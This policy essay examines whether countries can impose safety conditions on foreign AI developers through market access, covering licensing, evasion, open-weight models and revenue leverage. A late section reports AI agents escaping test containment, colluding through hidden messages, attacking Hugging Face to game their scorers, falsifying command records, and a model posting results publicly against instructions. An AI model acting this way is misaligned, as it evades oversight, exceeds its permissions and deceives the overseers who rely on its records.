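The United States already excludes some software because of who made it. A Commerce Department rule that took effect in March 2025 bars the sale of new passenger cars with certain software from companies owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia. The ban starts with model year 2027 and covers software for automated driving and for connecting a car to outside networks. It is meant to prevent spying and sabotage.

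Carmakers and importers must investigate their own suppliers and submit declarations that they comply. Officials do not test the software or ask how its developers wrote it. Relying on these declarations is much cheaper than inspecting laboratories, but it depends on what suppliers disclose about their ownership and subcontractors.

A company that remains under Chinese control might not avoid the proposed rule by moving to another country. Polestar, a Swedish car brand controlled by the Chinese group Geely, warned in 2024 that the rule would in effect bar it from selling cars in the United States, even those built in South Carolina. A test based on ownership as well as location would make it harder for AI developers to escape a rule by relocating.

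Companies can apply for individual permission, but the rule offers China no way to earn approval by tightening its own regulations, so it gives the Chinese government no reason to adopt better standards. It can still keep out suppliers that Washington distrusts. The AI Act leaves foreign developers more room to qualify, because its requirements depend on what they do rather than who owns them.

### One developer's application

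No government runs a full licensing procedure for foreign frontier models, but most of the steps in such a procedure already exist somewhere. Suppose Canada admitted advanced models only from developers that meet its safety standard on all their large training runs. An Indian company that trains its models in Malaysia wants to sell them in Canada.

The company applies through a representative in Canada, who can receive orders and fines. It lists the model it wants to sell and every other model it has trained above the compute threshold, including those it uses only internally, and states where each training run took place. The regulator needs this list to know what else to ask about.

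The company then submits its safety test results, its plans for protecting the model from theft, and a log of past incidents. The owner of the Malaysian data centre confirms how much computing power each run used. If records are missing, the regulator makes an unfavourable assumption, as happens under the EU's carbon charge. For example, it might assume that an untested model can help with cyberattacks and require safeguards against that.

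Next, outside experts test the models. The company pays them, but the regulator chooses them, so they do not lose business by finding problems. They test the version for sale and the same model with its safeguards removed, which shows what a thief could do with it. Some of the testing has to happen at the company's offices in India. If the Indian government forbids it, Canada must keep the company out, rely on Indian officials' findings or accept weaker evidence.

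Suppose the testers find that the model gives useful advice on making a toxin, and the company offers to add a filter. The regulator admits the model once the filter passes a second test, and legally requires the company to keep the filter in place. It also approves the company's safety procedures, because developers update their models too often for officials to test every version. The company must apply again only when it trains a much larger model or its tests reveal a dangerous new ability.

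After approval, the company has three days to report any serious incident, wherever it happens. Inspectors visit every year at short notice. They also take reports from employees, the data centre and other companies, since a developer may not notice that its agent has escaped.

The following spring an agent escapes from a test in Malaysia, and the company reports it a month late. The regulator stops sales to new customers at once. It gives hospitals and other existing customers 60 days to switch, unless the model itself is dangerous. To regain approval, the company must explain the escape, repair its test environment and pass another inspection.

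The company can appeal. The EU's AI Act gives developers procedural rights borrowed from product-safety law, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. Under that law, officials must give reasons for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before they act, though they can act first in an emergency. In the Canadian example, an independent tribunal hears the case while the suspension stays in force. The company could lose months of sales if the suspension is mistaken, but if every appeal lifted the suspension, a company could keep selling a dangerous model by prolonging the case.

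If Canada had certified both India and Malaysia, the company could have skipped most of the application. Indian and Malaysian regulators would have examined the company, and Canada would have checked their work every few years. But after the escape, Canada would have had to decide whether one company had failed or its regulators had. Withdrawing certification from Malaysia would shut out every developer that trains there. Canada could instead put pressure on the Malaysian government by copying the FAA and freezing new sales from the country while leaving existing services running.

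## How easily could AI services get around the conditions?

Suppose Canada refuses to admit the Indian company's model, but some Canadians still want it. They could connect through a server in another country or buy access from a reseller. A Canadian software firm could build the model into its own product. If the model is open-weight, Canadians could run it on their own computers, or train it further and release the result under a new name. A Canadian business could also hire a contractor abroad who uses the model and sends back only a finished report or code.

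None of these ways around the conditions involves a shipment, whereas smugglers of ozone-depleting chemicals had to get cylinders past customs officers. The people best placed to notice the evasion mostly work outside government.

| Route | Who could detect it | Cost of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting through another country | The provider, from payment details and patterns of use; employers, on their own devices | Low for providers and employers, high for a government that would have to monitor internet traffic |
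| Buying from a reseller | The provider, from accounts with unusually heavy use; banks, from payments to known resellers | Moderate, but it recurs because resellers come back under new names |
| A domestic product that calls the foreign model | The regulator, from the firm's contracts, invoices and network records | Low for a few large products, high for thousands of small ones |
| Running downloaded weights | A cloud company, if the model runs on its servers | Moderate in data centres, prohibitive on home computers |
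| A model derived from the excluded one | Anyone who can compare the two sets of weights | Low if both are public; otherwise an audit of the developer |
| Work done abroad with the model | An auditor with access to the contractor's records | High, because each contractor needs its own audit |

### Users who hide their location

Economists have closely studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023, though the case is old by the standards of AI. The country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot over privacy concerns and lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. During the ban, Italians could still reach ChatGPT by using a virtual private network (VPN) to route their traffic through a server in another country.

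Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day after it began, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on a scale of 0 to 100, and they averaged 21 points above it over the working week. The number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. Many people evidently looked for a way around the ban, but the economists had no daily data on VPN use, so they could not count how many found one.

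Studies of programmers' output are also inconclusive. An early version of the same research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), covered about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, releases of new software fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. The economists attributed this temporary drop to time spent getting round the ban. The 2024 version, which replaced this one, covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and found no significant effect on output overall.

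A separate analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, and noted that evasion makes such estimates too small. Programmers who lost ChatGPT could also still use GitHub's coding assistant. A small effect on output could therefore mean that people evaded the ban, switched tools, or had not relied on ChatGPT much.

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and evasion there lasted much longer. For *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy had ChatGPT polish thousands of scientific abstracts written before its release. They trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals, then ran it on scientific papers posted online. By August 2023 it flagged 22% of papers from China and 11% from countries with legal access. Users needed a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country, but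 sellers in restricted countries offered both, along with ready-made accounts.

The software also flagged 2–4% of papers written before ChatGPT existed, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Chinese scientists may also have wanted more help with English. But when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was still about 2 percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. The restrictions did not stop scientists from using ChatGPT, although the comparison does not measure how many more would have used it without them. Scientists who need to publish in English also have an unusually strong reason to evade such restrictions.

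OpenAI was trying to keep these users out, and in July 2024 it tightened its blocking because it kept detecting traffic from China. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models, which it does not offer in China. Providers can detect large-scale evasion, though often only after it has happened. A developer that a regulator had excluded against its will would have less reason to look for evasion, unless it had offices or other business in the country that exposed it to fines.

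People seem to evade less when they have a good legal alternative. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that in the second half of 2025 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia, where American companies restrict their services. These estimates may miss people who hide their location, but they suggest that most users settle for what they can easily get. A country would probably see little evasion if it excluded one of several similar models, but much more if it excluded a model far better than any it admitted.

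### What restrictions did to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app gained millions of users within days in January 2025, and regulators in several countries objected to how it handled personal data. Italy's data protection authority was the first to act. According to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (Garante Privacy, 2025), the companies behind DeepSeek told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

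The DeepSeek app had by then disappeared from Italian app stores, but Garante Privacy's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records that the website still worked and that registered users could still log in. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already installed the app could also keep using it. A company with no office or staff in the country could ignore much of the order, at least at first.

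South Korea had more success with a milder measure. DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users there in late January, second only to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. The company suspended new downloads from 15 February while it dealt with the privacy regulator's concerns. The website stayed open (ThaiCERT, *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns*, 2025), and existing users could keep using the app (DW, *DeepSeek*, 2025).

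After two months DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations. Downloads then resumed, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The suspension had stopped almost nobody from using DeepSeek, since anyone could open the website, but it had made it harder for the company to gain users in a large market.

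By the second half of 2025, few South Koreans used DeepSeek. The suspension may have contributed, but Microsoft attributes the low use to established alternatives that already met local needs. DeepSeek was also losing popularity where no regulator had restricted it. Its average monthly downloads fell by more than 72% from about 81 million after the first quarter of 2025, according to figures in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. Comparing South Korean use before and after February 2025 would therefore probably overstate the suspension's effect.

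### Foreign AI inside domestic products and services

A Canadian may use the Indian company's model without ever visiting its website. For example, a Toronto firm could sell software that sorts customers' complaints by sending each one to the excluded model through a server abroad, and the customers would see only the Toronto firm's name. The regulator could require the firm to declare which models its product uses, as the American rule on car software requires of carmakers, and check the declaration against the firm's invoices.

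A large firm that lied about meeting the conditions would risk a fine and damage to its reputation, and its competitors and employees might report it. Officials could not afford to audit every small developer, but they could investigate complaints and inspect a random sample, with penalties high enough to make up for the low chance of being caught.

Work done abroad is much harder to trace. If an engineering consultancy in another country uses the excluded model to write a report for a Canadian client, the client receives an ordinary document. Bao and colleagues tested two popular programs for detecting AI-written text and found that they seldom mislabeled human writing as AI-written but missed much of the text that ChatGPT had altered. The researchers' own software did better because they had trained it on the same kind of scientific abstract. It could estimate how common AI use was across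 thousands of papers, which is easier than proving that a particular consultant used AI. Even a client who proved that would not know which model the consultant had used.

Montreal Protocol members faced the same difficulty with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and gave up trying to restrict the boards. A client could ban the excluded model in its contract and reserve the right to inspect the consultant's records. This might be worth the effort for a bank's software, but probably not for a short report.

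This route is less dangerous than direct access in one respect, because the client gets only the finished work and cannot ask the model for help with a crime. But the excluded developer still earns money from it. It also puts Canadian consultants at a disadvantage if the excluded model is better or cheaper than the ones they are allowed to use, just as the carbon charge disadvantages European furniture makers.

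### Enforcement through intermediaries

A government can avoid policing millions of users by regulating the companies that connect them to the provider. The American law on TikTok, which Congress passed in April 2024, works this way. It barred app stores from distributing or updating the video app, and other companies from hosting it, from 19 January 2025 unless its owner, ByteDance, sold it.

An app store or hosting company that disobeyed the law could owe up to $5,000 for each American user it served. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was about $850 billion. Users did not break the law by opening the app.

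TikTok shut down for American users on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores until 13 February, when they had written assurances from the attorney general. The threat of enormous fines thus kept two of the world's largest companies complying for weeks after Trump's promise. Trump then postponed enforcement several times, and in January 2026 a joint venture controlled by other investors took over the American business.

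An AI provider would be harder to shut out than TikTok, which needed American advertisers and servers close to its viewers. A chatbot sends mostly text and can charge by subscription, so it loses less by operating from abroad. Removing its app does little to block the website, as the Italian and South Korean cases showed, though it does slow the growth in users. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that DeepSeek was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones in many of the places where it was popular. Phone makers may therefore matter as much as app stores.

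Payment firms can cut off a provider's income even when its website still works. In 2006 the US Congress made it illegal for online gambling sites to accept most payments from Americans and required banks and card companies to block them. PartyGaming, the largest poker company, left the American market. Some rivals stayed, and in 2011 prosecutors accused them of disguising payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. Blocking payments would similarly deter AI providers that care about their legal position. Others would have to pay to disguise their transactions, and free accounts would not be affected.

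Cloud companies choose which models to offer in their catalogues, so a regulator could easily order them to drop one. Cloud companies know less about what customers run on rented servers they manage themselves. A regulator could require cloud companies to ask these customers which models they run, and could penalise customers who give false answers.

Public procurement is the simplest tool, because the government is the buyer and writes the contract. Kansas bars its state agencies from using DeepSeek, and Indiana requires security conditions in state and local technology contracts, according to *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026). Such rules cover only government purchases, but a supplier that must remove a model from the product it sells to the state may find it easier to remove it for all customers.

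Companies sometimes restrict their use of AI services without being required to. Microsoft has banned its employees from using DeepSeek, yet it began offering DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model to its cloud customers in January 2025. A company may worry about sending its data to servers in China but not about running the same model on its own servers. A condition on how the developer trained the model would apply in both cases, so a regulator could not rely on companies' own caution to enforce it.

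Employees also get around company bans on AI tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% said that their organisations suspected or had evidence of staff using prohibited AI tools. An organisation could be in that group because of a single employee with a free chatbot account, so the figure does not measure how much work or spending is involved.

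### Access and revenue

How much evasion matters depends on the purpose of the condition. If Canada wants to keep a model that can help design a pathogen away from Canadian criminals, a single user who gets through may be too many. If it wants to make the developer adopt safer methods, some evasion does little harm as long as the developer still loses enough income.

Suppose the excluded provider had been earning 100 a year in Canada, 70 from firms and 30 from consumers. After the exclusion, 5% of firms' spending and 40% of consumers' spending still reaches it:

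> revenue kept = (70 × 0.05) + (30 × 0.40) = 3.5 + 12 = 15.5

The provider loses 84.5, even though a large share of consumers can still use the model. If resellers keep part of what those consumers pay, the provider loses more.

The percentages are invented, but firms have good reasons to evade less than consumers do. They have auditors and contracts, and a regulator can fine them. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so most of the evasion in Italy probably happened on private ones. An employee who secretly uses a free account gets access to the model without paying the provider.

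Outsourcing could change the result more than VPNs would. If firms shifted another 20% of their original spending to contractors abroad who use the excluded model, the provider would get back 14 and keep 29.5 in total. The provider would still lose heavily, but the outsourcing would be legal unless the condition also covered imported work, and even then it would be almost impossible to detect.

Italy and South Korea each got a provider to make changes even though many of their residents could still reach its service. OpenAI responded to the Italian regulator within a month, and DeepSeek rewrote its privacy policy in response to South Korea. These changes were easy to make, and a developer would need to expect a larger loss before it changed how it trains its models.

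### Open-weight models

The lost-revenue argument fails when the developer gives its model away. Suppose Canadian firms and consumers pay the same 100 a year to Canadian cloud companies to run a foreign open-weight model for them. The developer receives none of that money, so excluding it from the Canadian market would not reduce its revenue.

| | Paid foreign service | Free open-weight model on Canadian servers |
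|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue before exclusion | 100 | 0 |
| Developer's revenue after exclusion | 15.5 | 0 |
| Developer's loss | 84.5 | 0 |
| Canadian cloud companies' loss | 0 | Up to 84.5 |

The cloud companies would recover some of their loss by running admitted models instead. But the exclusion would still burden Canadian businesses and put no financial pressure on the developer.

Many open-weight developers sell services. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, charge for access to models on their own servers. If half of the 100 went to the developer's own service and the same share of spending evaded the conditions, the developer would lose about 42. The pressure on a developer therefore depends on how much it earns from hosting. One that publishes models for prestige, or because its government wants them to spread, might not care about the loss.

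Foreign open-weight models are already so common that excluding them would be disruptive. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, users had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. Of the new models adapted from a tracked model in February 2026, 70% were based on a Chinese one, up from 10% in November 2023. Almost all of these were based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

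Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated software downloads the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers counts only once. The figures are also worldwide, so they do not show how much any one country relies on foreign models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which remove some of the double counting. A regulator would need similar data.

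Other measures show a similar shift. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among scientific papers in 2026 that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight family and 22% used Qwen. OpenAI's open-weight models appeared in 0.7%. Commercial products are harder to count because companies don't have to disclose which model they use, but some have. Brian Chesky, chief executive of the American company Airbnb, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen.

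A regulator's chance of stopping people from using a downloaded model depends on the model's size. In a common format, each parameter takes up one byte of memory, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, where nobody else can see it. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes, or nine Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressed versions need less memory, but most people who want to use a model this large will still rent servers from a cloud company, which a regulator can supervise.

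Most of the models that are hardest to stop are not frontier AI. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of downloads. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens uses about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A condition limited to frontier models would not affect most home users. The gap between small models and frontier models may not last, because developers train small models on the answers of larger ones. Gomes warns that capable models that run on ordinary hardware already fall below the thresholds that trigger the strictest duties.

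Derived models add a further difficulty because their developers could hide which model they started from. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) includes a dataset of 189 official American and Chinese models and 1,792 that other people adapted from such models. The paper traced each adapted model to its parent mainly through its name and the base model its uploader declared. This relies on uploaders being honest, and some developers would leave out a Qwen base if declaring it kept their product off the market.

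An expert can often recognise an adapted model because its weights remain close to those of the original. The comparison is easy when both models' weights are public, but a company that keeps its adapted version private would have to give the regulator access. A model trained only on another model's answers has entirely different weights, so the regulator would have to look for evidence in the training records.

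Canada could instead let a domestic company take responsibility for an adapted model and put it through the safety tests, though the tests would not cover the original developer's conduct. EU guidelines make a company that modifies a model responsible for it only if the change is significant. Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications do not count as significant, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power.

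Governments also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to advanced models on its servers, as Sun reports, and the government lifted the controls on Mythos later that month. A similar order could not have cut off access to an open-weight model. If an excluded developer later met Canada's standard, its next model would be safer, but people could keep running the old one.

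## Would losing a market change what foreign developers build?

If the regulating country enforces its conditions and few people evade them, a foreign developer has three options. It can meet the safety standard everywhere, which makes all its models safer. It can meet the standard only for what it sells in that country, or it can leave the market and carry on as before.

### The cheapest of three options

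A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of 100, including 25 from the regulating country, and keeps 40% of its revenue after paying the costs of serving its customers. Leaving that country would therefore cost it 25 × 0.4 = 10 a year. Meeting the standard everywhere would cost 8, and a separate version for the regulating country would cost 3, so the developer builds the separate version.

If the rule covers the developer's conduct everywhere, a separate version no longer qualifies. Complying in full costs the developer 8 and leaving costs it 10, so it complies. But if the country supplies only 15 of its revenue, leaving costs 6, which is less than complying, so it leaves.

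| Revenue from the regulating country | Cost of leaving | Choice if the rule covers only the product on sale | Choice if the rule covers conduct everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | Separate version, at a cost of 3 | Full compliance, at a cost of 8 |
| 15 | 6 | Separate version, at a cost of 3 | Leaves |
| 5 | 2 | Leaves | Leaves |

With these costs, the developer prefers full compliance to leaving only if the country supplies more than 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20% of its revenue. It prefers making a separate version to leaving if the share is above 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5%. A country that supplies between 7.5% and 20% can therefore get a safer product for its own residents, but if it insists on safer conduct everywhere, the developer leaves and changes nothing.

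Evasion raises both thresholds. In the earlier example where Canadian firms outsourced work to contractors abroad, the excluded provider kept 29.5% of its Canadian revenue. If this developer kept the same share, leaving would cost it about 7 instead of 10, so it would leave rather than pay 8.

The cost of full compliance also depends on what the rule demands. A safety test costs about the same however many customers a model has, but a rule that delays every new model reduces the developer's sales worldwide. If the delay cut worldwide revenue by 10%, the developer would lose another 4 in profit. Full compliance would then cost 12, so the developer would give up even the market that supplies a quarter of its revenue. The threat of exclusion is therefore better suited to spreading tests and safeguards than limits on training.

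### Which safeguards can a developer keep to one country?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked when companies would apply the EU's planned AI rules to products they sell elsewhere. They thought this most likely where the EU market is large, where customers keep buying even if compliance makes a product pricier or less useful, and where making a separate version for other markets costs a lot. It costs most when the versions must diverge early in development, because the company must maintain two sets of technology.

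They wrote before the EU added its rules for general-purpose models, but the same reasoning applies to the safeguards a frontier AI standard might require.

| Safeguard | What it would take to apply it in only one country | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks dangerous answers | Switching the filter on according to the customer's location | Selective compliance |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | A second version of the finished model, updated separately | Could go either way |
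| Removing dangerous material from the training data | A second full training run | Compliance everywhere |
| Protecting the model from theft | Guarding some copies better than others, which is little use if thieves can take any copy | Compliance everywhere |
| Containing models during tests | Weaker containment for models the developer does not plan to sell there | Selective compliance, unless the rule covers every model |

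AI companies already vary their legal documents by market. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI publishes a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic adds a section for residents of Brazil, and Meta has separate AI terms for the United Kingdom. Meta's terms also prohibit users from uploading images of people from Illinois or Texas without legal authority to consent for them. Changing a legal document costs far less than changing a model, so this is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a rule on training.

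Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that many companies would extend China's strict rules to their products elsewhere, despite the size of the Chinese market. Companies often make special versions for China already, so they have paid much of the cost of keeping that market separate.

### How much revenue is at stake?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Meta earned a little under a quarter of its revenue in Europe. The EU accounts for only part of each figure, and most of the money comes from advertising. If the EU excluded one of their AI models, the company would therefore risk much less revenue, unless it had built the model so deeply into its search engine or advertising system that it could not offer one without the other.

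Chinese developers vary widely in how much they depend on foreign markets. MiniMax and Zhipu, two AI companies, published accounts before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, whereas Zhipu earned most of its revenue at home. The same market-access condition could therefore force MiniMax to change its methods but hardly affect Zhipu.

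In September 2025, Anthropic reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. But most of its revenue comes from businesses, so the number of users in a country is a poor guide to how much revenue it would lose by leaving.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Leaving a market wouldn't necessarily reduce that loss, because research and training would cost the same and Anthropic would lose whatever customers there pay beyond the cost of serving them. If the EU supplied 15% of revenue and 40% of that remained after the cost of service, leaving would cost Anthropic about $980 million every six months.

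Both percentages are guesses, but $980 million would pay for a lot of safety testing. Anthropic's revenue was also 14 times higher than a year earlier. The cost of testing a model does not grow with its sales, so a large market's leverage over a fast-growing developer should increase, at least for conditions that require only tests.

A developer might also lose customers outside the country that excludes it. A multinational bank may want the same model in all its offices, so it might switch suppliers everywhere if it can't use that model in Frankfurt. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 5% each on average. Losing one of them worldwide could reduce revenue as much as losing the market of a medium-sized country.

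### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have sometimes kept AI products out of the EU, though usually for a limited time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research organisation GovAI, examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the United Kingdom. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

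GovAI found 68 delays or non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Nine of the 68 had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but the data end before the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models.

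Some companies withheld only part of a product. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model when it came out in 2024, but Europeans had to wait 71 days to use it on Anthropic's website, though European software developers could build it into their own products from the first day.

The EU and the United Kingdom have similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the EU's longer list of delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI. A country that explained its safety standard early would reduce the cost of complying, so it could set a stricter standard without driving developers away.

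In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market. This suggests that leading developers now usually prefer to comply with European rules. It does not show whether they changed their models for everyone or only for Europeans.

Assistants that act on a user's behalf have since had more trouble reaching the EU. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reports that Apple's Siri AI, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots had all launched in the United States by October but were largely unavailable in the EU.

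Apple's dispute with the European Commission is about competition rather than safety. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest technology platforms, requires Apple to give rival assistants the same access to iPhones and iPads as its own assistant has. Apple argues that this would endanger users' privacy, but the Commission rejects that argument. According to Heute's *Apple-KI*, Europeans can still use Siri AI on a Mac, while the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman considers late March 2027 the earliest likely date for the iPhone and iPad. An earlier set of Apple's AI features reached the EU about five months after other markets, according to Infobae's *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (2026).

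A company can also withhold a product to put pressure on the regulator. Apple and the European Commission each blame the other for a delayed EU rollout (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026), and European iPhone owners may well side with Apple. A government that excludes a popular model should expect the same contest for public opinion.

### The model that attacked Hugging Face was not for sale

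The strongest objection to market-access conditions is that a model can do harm before anyone buys it. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July breach of Hugging Face mainly to one of them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access.

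The agents discovered that the service supplying their software also let them leave messages for each other and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many could not complete their tasks and were looking for a way to trick the software that scored them. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, along with previously unknown flaws, to run code on dozens of the company's servers and obtain some private data.

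OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, engineers rebuilt the overloaded software service, which erased the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had found a new way to communicate. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

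The main model involved in the breach had no customers to lose, and the breach was not the only one. *OpenAI models escaped a cyber test* describes another OpenAI model that was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its test environment, then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

Developers are also making more use of AI in their own research. In its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic warns that this may cause its models' capabilities to advance faster than its safeguards. An unreleased model that helps build the next one is valuable to its developer even if nobody pays to use it. Suppose this internal use is worth 20 a year to the developer in the worked case, and a rule would forbid it. The developer would rather leave the market and lose 10 than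 comply and lose 20.

### What would inspectors need to see?

A condition on the developer's conduct can cover testing and internal use as well as sales. Canada could require a developer to declare its unreleased models, as in the earlier example, and also to stop an experiment whenever an agent escapes its test environment. If OpenAI had followed such a rule, it would have stopped its experiments in late May, more than six weeks before the attack.

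But the rule would have worked only if the people applying it understood what was happening. The OpenAI managers who dealt with the problems in early July did not know that agents had been using the software service as a message board, and an inspector who relied on their account would not have known either. Inspectors would need direct access to security alerts and to the records of what agents did. The rule would also have to require a halt after any escape, rather than leave the decision to staff who might consider the escape harmless.

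Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. For their investigation, OpenAI invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in total. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, most of them too long for a person to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI gave them the roughly $400,000 of computing credits they used.

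OpenAI also decided which dates and questions Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and could remove confidential information from their report. They say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that while drafting the report they considered whether harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

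A regulator's future access should not depend on the developer's goodwill. The regulator would need a legal right to choose what to examine, backed by the threat of excluding the developer from the market if it refused. It would also need records that neither the developer nor its AI agents could alter. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents had in places made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran.

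METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such access would help explain why a model misbehaved, but it would make governments even more reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

Finding undeclared models would be harder still. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a data centre's records could reveal it. An experiment with a finished model needs far less computing power and may look like ordinary use. The EU's cybersecurity agency already tests most of the leading models, according to a Commission spokesman quoted in Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. However, the agency can test only the models that developers give it.

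The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Act covers a model's whole life cycle (Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)). But the Act exempts research models, so a market-access condition modelled on it would have to explicitly cover unreleased models to prevent incidents like OpenAI's.

### Developers with little to lose abroad

A developer that earns nearly all its revenue at home can ignore a foreign market, as DeepSeek did when it told the Italian authorities that it did not operate in Italy. State support has a similar effect. Sber, a bank controlled by the Russian government, develops its GigaChat models mainly for Russian users. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which gives away its Falcon models. Neither is among the world's leading developers, but a government willing to spend more could support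 a leading developer even if it had no foreign customers.

Market-access conditions are even less likely to influence military laboratories, because they may sell nothing. A military customer can also press a commercial developer to act against a safety rule. CFG's *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted access and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously reserved for firms with links to hostile governments. A federal judge then intervened.

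Suppose the developer in the worked case has a defence contract that earns a profit of 15 a year, and its government will cancel the contract if foreign inspectors enter the laboratory. Full compliance would then cost 23 instead of 8. Compliance would be worthwhile only if the regulating country supplied more than half of the developer's revenue.

For now, the most capable models come mainly from companies that sell worldwide, so a large market has some influence over much of frontier development. It would lose that influence if governments took over the most advanced work or if companies kept their best models for themselves.

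### Would lost revenue slow them down?

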